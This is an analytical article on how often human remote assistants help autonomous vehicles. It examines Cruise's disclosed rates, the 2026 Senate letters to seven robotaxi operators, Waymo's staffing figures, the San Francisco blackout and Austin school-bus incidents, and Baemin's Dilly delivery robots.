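Cruise's ratio of cars to assistants can be checked against the share of time its cars spent in remote assistance sessions. If each session occupies an assistant for as long as it is open, 15 cars at 2% keep one assistant busy 30% of the time, and 20 cars at 4% keep one busy 80% of the time. The staffing was therefore sufficient on average, but an assistant also has to be free when a request arrives. Suppose 200 cars share ten assistants. At 4%, an average of eight sessions are open at once, and the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing, gives a 41% chance that all ten assistants are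 busy when a new request arrives. At 2%, the chance is about 1%.

Only the second case fits the claim that staff answered 98% of sessions within three seconds, so Cruise's true numbers were probably nearer the favourable ends of its ranges, unless it had more assistants on duty at busy times. Vogt did write that Cruise deliberately overstaffed to handle local bursts of requests.

### What people made of the numbers

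Gary Marcus wrote *Could Cruise be the Theranos of AI?* before Vogt replied, comparing the company to the blood-testing firm that had deceived its investors. He read the staffing figure as 1.5 "external operators" for every car, but cautioned that nobody yet knew what the numbers referred to and that the interventions might be minor. Many later accounts dropped this caveat. When Vogt's comment appeared, Marcus took it as essentially a confirmation.

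In *Rethinking “driverless cars”*, Marcus called the arrangement driver assistance with the assistant outside the car. This comparison has the same weakness as Koopman's Level 2 suggestion, because one person assigned to 15 to 20 cars cannot constantly supervise them all.

*Robotaxi Economics* turned the staffing figure into a daily cost per car. It priced an Uber driver at $144 for an eight-hour day. A Cruise car cost $306 a day, $162 more than the driver, with $90 for equipment and $216 for 1.5 workers at the same pay. The post called the workers "remote drivers", but by Cruise's ratio of one assistant per 15 to 20 cars, remote assistants would account for only $7 to $10 of the $216. This error does not affect the cost argument, because if Cruise needed 1.5 people per car, it had to pay them whatever their jobs were.

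The experts Hawkins interviewed for *Robotaxi companies have a serious trust issue* were also more concerned about the business than about safety. Bryan Reimer of MIT was not surprised by the frequency, and counted it among the hidden challenges of automated ride-hailing. Raj Rajkumar of Carnegie Mellon said that each car now potentially had its own remote operator, who was probably paid more than a cab driver, but Cruise's ratio, if accurate, rules out one operator per car.

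By contrast, in *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?*, posted on his own site under the name brad (2023), Brad Templeton argued that a few requests an hour had nothing to do with safety and did not hurt commercial viability. His frequency is about right, since a session every four to five miles at 12 mph works out to 2.4 to 3 an hour. In *Shocker*, Teague was not surprised that a service still in testing needed occasional help, though he reported Vogt's 2–4% as "roughly four percent".

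Other retellings changed the figures further:

- Brooks (2023), in *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part III*, wrote that people had intervened in "almost 5 percent of the rides". The roboticist had apparently turned a share of time into a share of rides, and the difference is large. If a ride averaged five miles, as *Robotaxi Economics* guessed, a session every four to five miles would mean at least one per ride on average.
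- Michigan Public (2023) reported that remote workers had to intervene "to control" the cars every 2.5 to five miles. Cruise had denied that they controlled them.
- The Amalgamated Transit Union, or ATU, which represents bus and train drivers, later gave the interval as three to five miles.

Missy Cummings, an autonomous systems expert at George Mason University and a former adviser to the federal vehicle safety agency, told CNBC that she wanted to know whether the car had notified anyone on 2 October, and what that person did. None of the averages could show this, and Cruise declined to say. Cruise had told the California Public Utilities Commission that the car stopped on impact and contacted remote assistance, according to a commission judge quoted in a later comment under *Robotaxi Economics*. Cruise's description omitted the pull-over that followed.

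No rule required Cruise to publish any of this. Philip Koopman told Hawkins that companies tend to publish the numbers that regulators require or that make them look especially good. Cruise's disclosure did not start a trend. When Senator Markey's office asked seven companies in 2026 how often their cars needed help, all seven refused to say.

### Was the rate worth reducing?

Vogt argued that 2–4% was already so low that there was no "huge cost benefit to optimizing much further", and that having people review some situations was useful. Reuters had asked him in 2022 whether he could see a time without remote staff. He answered "Why?" and said that customers would have peace of mind knowing a person was there to help.

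The published figures support him on cost. At one assistant for every 15 cars, a fleet of 400 needs 27 assistants on duty. Keeping them on duty around the clock for three months would cost about $1.1 million at $18 an hour, the pay that *Robotaxi Economics* assumed for an Uber driver. GM lost $732 million on Cruise in the third quarter of 2023. Even at three times that pay, halving the requests would have saved less than 0.25% of the loss.

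His argument leaves out the effect on the street when a car stops to wait, which a city might care about more than Cruise's wage bill. Reuters pointed out that even 1% of the time, across thousands of cars, would add up to a lot of time spent stopped. Calling early reduces the waiting because a car can keep moving during a session, but the 2–4% figure combines moving and stopped time.

Vogt resigned on 19 November 2023, two weeks after his comment, and Cruise announced that it would lay off nearly a quarter of its staff. Fortune (2024) reported that in October 2024 some Cruise cars in Houston were running with nobody behind the wheel and a safety driver in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. GM ended the robotaxi programme that December, having spent more than $10 billion on it, according to the ATU. That left Tesla as the only American carmaker still pursuing robotaxis, according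 to Mathews (2024).

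## What seven US operators told the Senate in 2026

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to seven companies: Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, and May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, which develop or run self-driving passenger services. His question 1(c) asked how often their vehicles invoke remote assistance sessions, for example per vehicle-mile or per trip. Cruise had given reporters this figure for its own cars just over two years earlier. The question also asked what proportion of sessions "result in human input that alters the vehicle's driving plan".

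The second half of the question makes the first half far more useful. If a fleet opens 100 sessions per 1,000 miles and 15% of them change the plan, a session begins every 10 miles on average, but a person changes what a car does only about once every 67 miles. The two numbers would still leave out confirmations, in which a person approves the car's own plan without changing it.

No company supplied either number. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published all seven replies on 31 March, along with its report on them.

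### The seven replies

| Company | What remote staff may do | Who starts a session | What the company wrote about frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | The truck | It "varies" |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices, or approve the vehicle's own | Unclear; the company writes of staff initiating sessions | It changes continually, and the numbers are confidential and not comparable |
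| Motional | Approve a plan, suggest another path, direct the car to a safe stop | The car | Only how the mix of requests has changed |
| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" | Unclear; staff help when the car is uncertain | Nothing |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car, and as a last resort drive it | The car or a rider | Nothing; the reply skips the question |
| Waymo | Answer questions, check the cabin, suggest paths | The car | Requests per mile have fallen, most end without an answer, and the rate is confidential |
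| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | The car | Nothing |

Tesla was the only company to report that its staff may drive a car remotely in ordinary service. In Tesla's letter, policy director Karen Steakley described this as a last resort after every other remedy has failed. She wrote that an operator can take control only at 2 mph or less, after which the software caps the speed at 10 mph, but elsewhere in the letter she wrote that direct input begins only from a standstill. Remote driving is meant to move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or Tesla employee to reach it, so it also lowers Tesla's count of on-site recoveries.

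Network delay matters more when staff drive a car remotely than when they only give advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that no research has set a limit for remote assistance. At 10 mph, a car travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. Tesla, the company with the most need of a short delay, disclosed neither its delay nor how often its staff drive.

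Even a full count of Tesla's remote sessions would have left out much of the human help. TechSpot reported that most of the company's roughly 50 robotaxis in Austin still had a safety operator in the front passenger seat when the letters came out.

Waymo has a milder tool for moving a stuck car. If a car stops in a lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent could prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo wrote that nobody had used the tool outside training and that the company has never used remote driving. The first real use might count as remote driving, because under J3016 a remote person who performs even part of the steering in real time is driving.

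The column on who starts a session shows little about how much the person then does. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026), a taxonomy of the field, lists help at the vehicle's request under both remote assistance and remote driving. Tesla's procedure is an example of remote driving, since a car's request can end with a person driving it. So a company's statement that its staff act only on request does not establish whether they assist the vehicle or drive it.

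The seven companies don't mean the same thing by a session either. Waymo counts requests that the car sends. Aurora starts recording a session when a specialist opens the assistance software, so a request that the truck withdrew before then might not be recorded as a session. May Mobility referred to "the rate at which our RAA team initiates sessions" (RAA is its term for a remote assistance agent), which suggests that it counts sessions started by a person, although the wording may just be loose. If all three had answered question 1(c) honestly, they would have reported three different measures under the same name.

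### Reasons for giving no rate

Waymo gave the longest explanation. It counts requests by city and time of day and uses the counts to plan staffing, but it told Markey that the raw number is "not material to understanding the performance" of its driving system. It said its cars ask for context even when they could confidently proceed, and that they resolve "a vast majority" of requests before an agent answers. Some requests involve tasks unrelated to driving, such as checking whether a cabin is occupied or clean, so the total would rise if Waymo inspected cabins more often.

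These are good reasons not to publish the raw count alone. They don't explain why Waymo withheld the number of answered requests per mile, or the share that changed the driving plan, which Markey had also asked for. "A vast majority" is too vague to stand in for that share. People would answer 40% of requests if cars withdrew 60%, but only 5% if cars withdrew 95%. Waymo used three phrases for what seems to be the same quantity ("a significant portion", "most of the time" and "a vast majority"), and a reader can't tell which is most accurate.

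Waymo also wrote that better software had "materially reduced" requests per mile over time. It gave no starting rate, ending rate or dates, so nobody outside the company can check the claim or tell how large the reduction was.

Waymo also argued that the rate would show competitors its engineering progress, its growth plans and how it runs customer service. This is plausible for a table of requests by city, hour and cause, which a rival could use to work out where the software performs poorly. A single annual figure for the whole fleet would reveal much less. Waymo was also inconsistent about what it protects, because it listed operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential in a letter that gives both the size of its fleet and the number of agents on duty.

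May Mobility objected that the technology changes fast, that past results don't predict future ones, and that without standardised metrics the numbers "aren't comparable and could be misleading". The industry does lack a standard, as the three meanings of a session show. That is a reason not to rank companies, but a single company could still publish its own rate each year and explain how it counts. Dating each figure would also address the pace of change. Companies will have trouble agreeing on a definition if none of them publishes one.

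The other companies said less:

- For Aurora, Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that the frequency varies and that the company is confident its trucks have the support they need. Aurora called operational details proprietary and offered a private briefing.
- Nuro argued that specifics could create security weaknesses, compromise privacy or disclose confidential information. It did not explain how a rate per mile could do the first two.
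- Tesla printed Markey's questions one by one and answered them, but went from 1(b) straight to 1(d). Near the end it wrote that "certain aspects of other inquiries" would reveal trade secrets.
- Zoox described its remote staff over three pages without mentioning frequency or giving a reason for leaving it out.

Motional was the only operator to give numbers, though it did not give a rate. About 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 were for help with unusual static obstacles, compared with about 6% by 2026. The company credits better lane changing and avoidance, and presents the change as a measurable improvement.

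A change in the mix of interactions does not show whether the total rate rose or fell. Suppose that Motional's cars had 100 interactions per 10,000 miles in 2022, of which 90 concerned static obstacles and 10 concerned something else. If the other kinds stayed at 10 and now make up 94%, the total has dropped to about 11. If the total is still 100, static obstacles account for 6 and everything else for 94, so the other kinds of help are more than nine times as frequent as before. The percentages are consistent with both cases, but they do show that help with static obstacles became less frequent per mile unless the total rate rose to at least 15 times its 2022 level.

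### Waymo's staffing figures

Waymo withheld the rate but published enough to put a limit on it. The roughly 70 agents on duty at any given time supported more than four million miles and 400,000 trips a week. Journalists mostly compared the number of agents with the size of the fleet. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, for example, described about 70 agents "overseeing some 3,000 robotaxis", which works out to about one agent per 43 cars.

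That ratio overstates the number of cars per agent because it includes cars that are off the road. The earlier estimate, without those cars, was about 23 per agent. "Overseeing" is also misleading, because Waymo says its agents wait in a pool, answer one request and return to it, rather than watching particular cars.

Dividing agent time by miles avoids both problems and needs no assumption about speed. A week has 604,800 seconds, so:

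agent time per mile = 70 × 604,800 s ÷ 4,000,000 miles = 10.6 s

agent time per trip = 70 × 604,800 s ÷ 400,000 trips = 106 s

Both results are upper limits on the time spent answering cars, if 70 is a fair average for the number of agents over the week. The 70 agents include the Event Response Team, which also handles collisions, police and tow trucks. Agents also spend time waiting for work, and they may start reading requests that the car then withdraws. Waymo gave its miles and trips as "more than" the round numbers used here.

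The number of answers that fit into 10.6 seconds per mile depends on how busy the agents are and how long an answer takes:

miles per answer = mean seconds per answer ÷ (share of time busy × 10.6)

| Share of agents' time spent answering | 10 s per answer | 30 s per answer | 60 s per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.4 miles | 28 miles | 57 miles |
| 50% | 1.9 miles | 5.7 miles | 11 miles |
| 80% | 1.2 miles | 3.5 miles | 7.1 miles |

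Critics and defenders of Waymo could each find support in this table. If agents are busy half the time and take 30 seconds per answer, the company's cars receive an answer every 5.7 miles, or nearly two per trip, since the average trip accounts for ten miles of driving, including empty miles. If agents are busy a tenth of the time and take a minute per answer, the cars receive one every 57 miles, and at least four trips in five involve no answer.

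Waymo wrote that an interaction "typically lasts only seconds", which makes the right-hand column less likely, though a few long path suggestions could raise the mean well above the typical case. How busy the agents are is harder to guess. Agents in a large pool can be busy more of the time than agents in a small one without delaying requests. If any of the 70 could take any request, they could be busy 80% of the time and only about 5% of requests would have to wait, by the Erlang C formula used earlier for Cruise. The agents are probably idle more than that, because Waymo matches each request with an agent certified for that kind of task and demand bunches at busy hours.

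The companies have the missing quantities. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are in real time, and if the staff are overloaded, it takes robotaxis out of service or calls in more people. For Waymo, either the average handling time or the share of time its agents are busy would remove one of the table's two unknowns, and both together would give the rate.

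Withdrawn requests make the raw count look much worse. If Waymo's cars withdraw nine requests in ten, one answered request every 5.7 miles means one request about every 0.6 miles, and one answered request every 57 miles means one request every 5.7 miles. In the second case, a company might reasonably worry about headlines saying its cars call for help every six miles.

If Cruise's cars averaged 12 mph, as assumed earlier, one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars meant 15 to 20 seconds of remote staff time per mile. Waymo used at most 10.6 seconds, or roughly half to 70% as much. Some of the difference may be due to spare capacity at Cruise rather than better driving by Waymo's cars. Cruise said that it deliberately overstaffed, and it also had a smaller fleet, which needs proportionally more spare staff.

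The figures show that people in an office are not driving the cars, contrary to a popular suspicion. At the 15 mph assumed earlier for Waymo, a mile takes 240 seconds, and the 10.6 seconds of agent time per mile is 4.4% of that. If each session takes up one agent, sessions could fill at most 4.4% of driving time, even if every agent worked without a pause. Cruise reported 2–4%, so Waymo's share was probably no higher and may have been much lower.

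### Should the companies publish?

Markey's office argues that cars which frequently get help "still rely heavily on human intervention", regardless of who controls the steering, and that the public deserves to know how often this happens when companies make bold safety claims. It also says the public was largely unaware of the use of remote staff before the investigation. Miller (2026), in *Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous*, disputes this, saying that Waymo had published a detailed description in 2024 and people weren't paying attention. Apart from Cruise's rate, which had been in the news in 2023, the public did not know how often the cars got help.

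Missy Cummings, who had asked in 2023 what Cruise's remote staff did on the night of its crash, told Wired that companies don't disclose how often assistants are involved "because then it would make it clear how not-capable these systems really are", as Futurism reports. If people knew, she said, they would see how far away truly autonomous vehicles are.

This view has some merit, because a company with an impressively low rate would have good reason to advertise it, and none of the seven did. But a company with a low rate might also stay silent after seeing the press describe Cruise's sessions as "interventions" and some later accounts describe them as remote control. The silence is therefore weak evidence about the rates. The staffing calculation is better evidence, and it only partly fits Cummings's view. Waymo's cars could be getting an answer from a person every few miles, but people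 can be attending to them for only a small fraction of the time they drive.

Miller defends asking for help as good design. A car that meets irregular cones at roadworks and asks which lane is open does better than one that freezes or guesses. He compares it to a taxi driver who radios the dispatcher, but taxi drivers don't ask their dispatchers to judge a traffic light or a stop sign, as some cars ask remote staff to do. Nor can companies use his argument to justify secrecy. If requests are a normal part of a well-designed service, publishing their number should do little harm once the public gets used to it, and Miller criticises the industry for preferring not to highlight its use of remote staff.

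Markey (2026) conceded part of Miller's point in his letter asking the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, to investigate. He wrote that remote operators "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important redundancy. A high intervention rate therefore does not by itself count against a company.

The rate also matters for safety because it measures how many chances people have to make a mistake. Several companies wrote that their software alone is responsible for safe driving. Koopman, in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, rejects the implication that remote staff have no safety role, since they help decide, for example, whether a car may pass a stopped school bus. Markey's report cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant.

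Waymo's staffing figures show how much the number of mistakes could vary with the unknown rate of answers. An answer every 5.7 miles would mean about 700,000 answers a week, and an answer every 57 miles about 70,000. Assuming, for illustration, that one answer in 10,000 is wrong, the agents would make about 70 mistakes a week at the first rate and 7 at the second. The software would catch some of them, and many would be harmless, such as a wrong report on a dirty seat. None of the seven operators published the number of answers, the share that were wrong or the share of wrong answers that the software rejected, all of which an outsider needs to judge the risk from human advice.

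A breakdown by kind of request would also help assess Markey's other complaints. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, where they must hold a local driving licence rather than an American one. Their connection to the cars has a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, compared with 150 from the US centres. The extra delay hardly matters if an answer takes several seconds. The licence doesn't matter for a cabin check but could matter a lot for a question about American road rules. Waymo reserves its most complex tasks for staff in the United States, but it did not tell Markey how many questions about traffic rules go to agents in the Philippines.

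Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026) reports what worries Cummings most about remote work. Drawing on her experience with the military, she warns that a slow connection or a stressed operator could cause deaths, especially in a crisis. A fleet's average rate would not show this danger, because it could be low even if a power cut or a flood sends hundreds of requests to the same 70 people at once. The rate in the busiest hour, and how long cars waited during it, would measure the danger better.

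None of the companies raised the risk that public disclosure could make cars less safe. Koopman had already warned that pressure to lower the number of requests can do this. In a reworked version of his essay on remote drivers, he wrote that a company that reduces human involvement too much, or in the wrong way, might go out of business after a high-profile crash. A published ranking of companies would create pressure to lower the numbers, as California's disengagement reports did. Publishing confirmations, path suggestions and wrong answers separately would reduce that pressure, because a company that cut its requests by making its cars less cautious could then see its errors rise elsewhere in the same table.

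Companies could partly address the commercial objection by giving the figures to a regulator in confidence. Waymo wrote that it would not put the numbers in a letter that might become public "without legal assurance of proper protections", and Tesla and Aurora offered to discuss other channels. NHTSA could hold the detailed tables and publish one national rate per company, using the same counting rule for all. Markey's request to the agency did not include this arrangement, but his AV Safety Data Act, introduced in January 2026, would require companies to report miles and unplanned stoppages, according to his office.

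## Two Waymo incidents that an average rate does not show

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) described Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle of a junction, where drivers had to swerve around them. Just over three weeks later, in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car drove past a school bus that was picking up children, after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. Neither event would noticeably change a yearly average of how often Waymo's cars get help.

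### The power cut in San Francisco

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may cross, and waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post about the outage, explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment. According to the post, the checks had worked in smaller outages, but the company was now adapting them to the size of its fleet.

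The most detailed account is a filing of 30 January 2026 with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi rides. Waymo (2026) gives this sequence:

- **12 pm:** The first traffic lights fail. For some hours the cars have no notable trouble with them.
- **About 3 pm:** Waymo starts returning cars to the depot, because its own facilities have power cuts.
- **About 5 pm:** Confirmation requests begin to exceed their usual volume markedly. Assistants take longer to answer, and some cars stand at dark junctions while they wait, which adds to the congestion.
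- **About 5:55 pm:** Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up efforts to park its cars or call them back.
- **The next day:** Service resumes, except in limited areas that still have no power.

The filing does not give the number of requests, the usual volume or the response times. It also does not explain why the surge began five hours after the first lights failed.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area, and the company logged 1,593 "stoppage events" there. The Commission defines these as stops of 120 seconds or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Over 96% ended with the car driving on autonomously. Somebody had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, of which there were at most 63, and some of those cars had parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved.

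The county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both reported the 1,593 stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice the number of Waymo cars in the area. The cars averaged about two stops each, though some may have stopped many times and others not at all.

The count of stops is also a poor measure of the disruption. It includes ordinary traffic delays, such as waiting behind another stationary vehicle, and Waymo says nobody can always be certain that the car needed the help without an expert review of each stop. But it leaves out a car that blocked a junction for 110 seconds, and it counts a 50-minute stop the same as a two-minute one. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA.

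Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every stop of two minutes or more happened at a different crossing, over three quarters of the crossings had no such stop. This somewhat supports the company's claim that its cars handled the "vast majority" of situations.

The stops barely change an average. At Waymo's early-2026 pace of four million miles a week, they would add one long stop per 130,000 miles to a full year's rate. If each stop lasted the minimum of two minutes, the cars stood still for 53 hours in total, or 0.02% of the fleet's driving time in one week at the 15 mph assumed earlier. If each lasted ten minutes, the share would be 0.1%.

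The effect on the city was much larger than these percentages suggest. At least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, SFCTA reports. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Waymo's telephone line for first responders was also overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. A state law gave companies until July 2026 to start connecting such calls to a person within 30 seconds.

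Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that, at a conference before the Commission on 9 January, Waymo's representative spoke of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed first responders. The company claimed that the number of stops was confidential. It disclosed the number three weeks later but maintained the confidentiality claim for its regular quarterly reports.

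A similar event might not show up in California's new DMV reports, because only the stops that ended in a retrieval (at most 63 of the 1,593) would clearly count as immobilisations.

### Requests with a common cause

On a normal day, requests for help have separate causes, such as a delivery van in one street and roadworks in another city. They arrive at scattered times, so one group of assistants can serve a large fleet. In a power cut, hundreds of cars face the same problem within minutes. The Erlang C formula, used earlier to estimate waiting times at Cruise and Waymo, assumes that requests arrive independently, so it cannot predict how long cars would wait in a power cut.

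*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) analyses this problem for remote operators of driverless cars. In its model, each car that needs help creates several jobs at once, and these batches strongly affect how many operators a company needs. The paper suggests that requests in rapid succession may have much the same effect as a batch.

Suppose, as an invented example, that ten assistants each take 30 seconds per answer, so together they can answer 20 requests a minute. The fleet normally sends six a minute, which keeps the assistants busy 30% of the time. By the Erlang C formula, only about one request in 900 would have to wait.

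At 5 pm the lights fail in part of the city, and for ten minutes the fleet sends 40 requests a minute. The assistants fall behind by 20 requests a minute, so by 5:10 there are 200 cars waiting.

wait for a car that asks at 5:10 = 200 requests ÷ 20 answers per minute = 10 minutes

The fleet then goes back to sending six requests a minute, and the assistants clear the queue by about 5:24.

| Period | Requests | Mean wait | Longest wait |
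|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pm to 6 pm | 700 | 3.5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| The other 23 hours | 8,280 | Almost none | A few seconds |
| Whole day | 8,980 | 16 seconds | 10 minutes |

About 390 requests wait two minutes or more, even though the mean wait is only 16 seconds. The power cut causes about 270 of these, all from cars in the same part of the city, and the other 120 or so are ordinary requests stuck in the same queue. Hourly totals would not show the problem either, because the cars send only 700 requests between 5 and 6 pm and the assistants could answer 1,200.

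A real queue could also make itself longer, because a car waiting in a lane holds up the cars behind it, and these may then ask for help too. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. He speculated that poor sorting of requests could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. For example, if assistants answer requests in order of arrival, they may help a car that cannot move because the car in front of it is still waiting for help.

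The company could prevent the invented queue by doubling the number of assistants to 20, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day, or by changing the software so that the power cut causes 60% fewer extra requests. Waymo emphasised the software. According to its filing, it can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can act sooner.

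Waymo told the city that it had also improved staffing for major incidents, trained its hotline staff further and set up a system to prioritise problems. It would not say how many people it had added. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, said the company analyses demand in detail and can add remote assistance to match. This did not prevent the backlog on 20 December. Myrna Melgar, the supervisor who chaired the hearing, told KQED that Waymo's support system was "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster.

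The software change is probably the more efficient remedy for power cuts, but it applies only to them. An earthquake, a flood or a failed mobile network would cause different problems, and without a network the cars might not be able to reach an assistant at all.

The outage also weakens a common defence of remote assistance, that a Level 4 car does not depend on a prompt answer because it can stop safely without one. Smith says that a system that pauses in an active lane while it waits, when a human driver would not, is arguably closer to Level 3. The SAE standard's current wording, "a stable, stopped condition", could describe a car that is blocking an ambulance, and Smith wants the standard to set a minimum for what counts as a safe stop.

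### The school bus in Austin

In March 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, in clear weather and daylight, a school bus heading west had stopped in the right lane of an undivided street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms were out.

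An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

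The NTSB has not determined a probable cause. When it opened the investigation in January, it expected to need 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The preliminary report does not explain why the assistant answered "No", what the camera images showed or how long the answer took. The wording of the question may have contributed, since it combines whether the vehicle is a school bus with whether its signals are active.

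The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the assistant lacked an American driving licence or saw outdated images because of a slow connection. Neither explanation seems likely, because the assistant was in Michigan, where Waymo's policy of accepting local licences abroad did not apply, and a delay of a fraction of a second hardly matters when both vehicles are standing still. The office's much better question was why the car followed unsafe advice when Waymo says its software can reject it. The software had stopped the car as a precaution, and the car set off after a person gave the wrong answer.

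An intervention count would record this as one answered request, the same as a correct "Yes". Measures based on time could even make the mistake look better, because a quick wrong answer takes less time than a slow, careful one. If Waymo's assistants give between 70,000 and 700,000 answers a week, as estimated earlier from its staffing, one more error would lower their accuracy for the week by about 0.001 percentage points at most.

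The stop may not have lasted the 120 seconds that California's definition of a stoppage requires, and there was no crash to report. The bus had its own external cameras, including some that film vehicles passing the stop arms. Without such footage, people outside Waymo might never have learned of the incident.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that the cars handle thousands of school bus encounters safely every week and that none of the events under investigation involved a collision. He was confident that the cars do better than human drivers, and he pointed out that Austin had recorded more than 10,000 violations a year by humans. Waymo had at least two dozen at the time. These totals aren't enough to compare the two groups, because they don't include how often either one met a stopped bus.

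Other Waymo violations came from a software defect that let cars set off again before a bus had switched off its lights or pulled in its stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the notice for a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles. Waymo had updated the software by November 2025, about two months before the assistant's wrong answer. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that the NTSB later looked into another case, from 25 March 2026.

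On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations it was reviewing had happened afterwards. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). To judge the update, NHTSA will need to know which violations happened because the software set off on its own and which happened because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer, and the number of violations does not show this.

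## Delivery robots: share of distance, help per delivery and robots per operator

The seven US operators would not tell the Senate how often people help their vehicles. On 2 December 2026 Woowa Brothers, the company behind the South Korean food delivery app Baemin, volunteered several such figures for its pavement robots. The robots, called Dilly, carry groceries from a Baemin shop in the Gangnam district of Seoul to the ground floor of customers' buildings. The Korea Times' *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* gives the main claims:

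- The robots cover 99.2% of their distance without human intervention.
- Remote interventions per delivery have fallen to about one-eighth of their initial level.
- One remote operator can oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three.
- The robots drive more than 7,000 km a month autonomously, up from 56 km at launch in February 2025.

All four are the company's own figures. The robots have the official safety certificate required to use pavements. The test covers 16 items, including speed, stability, security and the control system, according to 중앙일보's *음식 싣고 도심 달린다…"곧 수도권 투입" 배민이 만든 이 로봇*. But Woowa obtained its certificates before December, so the certificates can't confirm the new figures.

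### What 99.2% of the distance leaves open

The 7,000 km counts only autonomous travel, as The Korea Herald's *Baemin’s delivery robots go 7,000 km a month on their own* (2026) makes clear, so the total is slightly higher:

total distance = 7,000 km ÷ 0.992 = 7,056 km a month

assisted distance = 7,056 km − 7,000 km = 56 km a month

This assumes that the 99.2% describes a recent month. It could instead cover the whole period since launch, in which the robots drove more than 40,000 km autonomously (변, 2026, *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다*). People would then have helped over roughly 320 km in total, and the current share may be higher than 99.2%.

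The 56 km could come from a few long interventions or many short ones. The table shows two possibilities, assuming 2 km of driving per delivery, which gives about 3,500 deliveries a month.

| | 100 m per intervention | 10 m per intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per month | 560 | 5,600 |
| Interventions per delivery | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| Interventions per delivery at launch, if eight times as many | 1.3 | 13 |

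At least five deliveries in six need no help in the left-hand column, while a typical delivery in the right-hand column needs help more than once. If the robots also drive back empty, covering 4 km per delivery, the rate of help per delivery doubles in both columns.

The figure could be even higher than 1.6, because help given to a stationary robot adds no distance. If an operator approved five road crossings on every delivery while the robot stood at the kerb, operators would give more than 17,000 approvals a month, and the robots would still cover 99.2% of their distance unassisted.

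Some reports changed the unit. The Korea Times' headline says the robots completed 99.2% of "journeys" without help, but its text says distance. In August, The Korea Times' *Woowa Brothers unveils smarter, faster delivery robot* (2026) said 99% of the robots' "services" involved no human, while 아시아투데이's *배민, 배달 로봇 딜리 신모델 B마트 배달 현장 투입* gave the figure as a share of distance. If 99.2% were a share of deliveries, only about 28 of the 3,500 deliveries each month would involve any help.

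### One-eighth of an unknown number

Woowa's announcement, as the newspapers reported it, gives neither the starting number of interventions per delivery nor the current one. A fall to one-eighth could be from eight to one, so that orders still need one intervention on average, or from 0.8 to 0.1, so that at least nine orders in ten need none.

Interventions fell slightly more per kilometre than per delivery, because the average distance per order rose by 17% between March 2025 and October 2026. If the fall to one-eighth per delivery covers about the same period, interventions per kilometre fell to about one-ninth.

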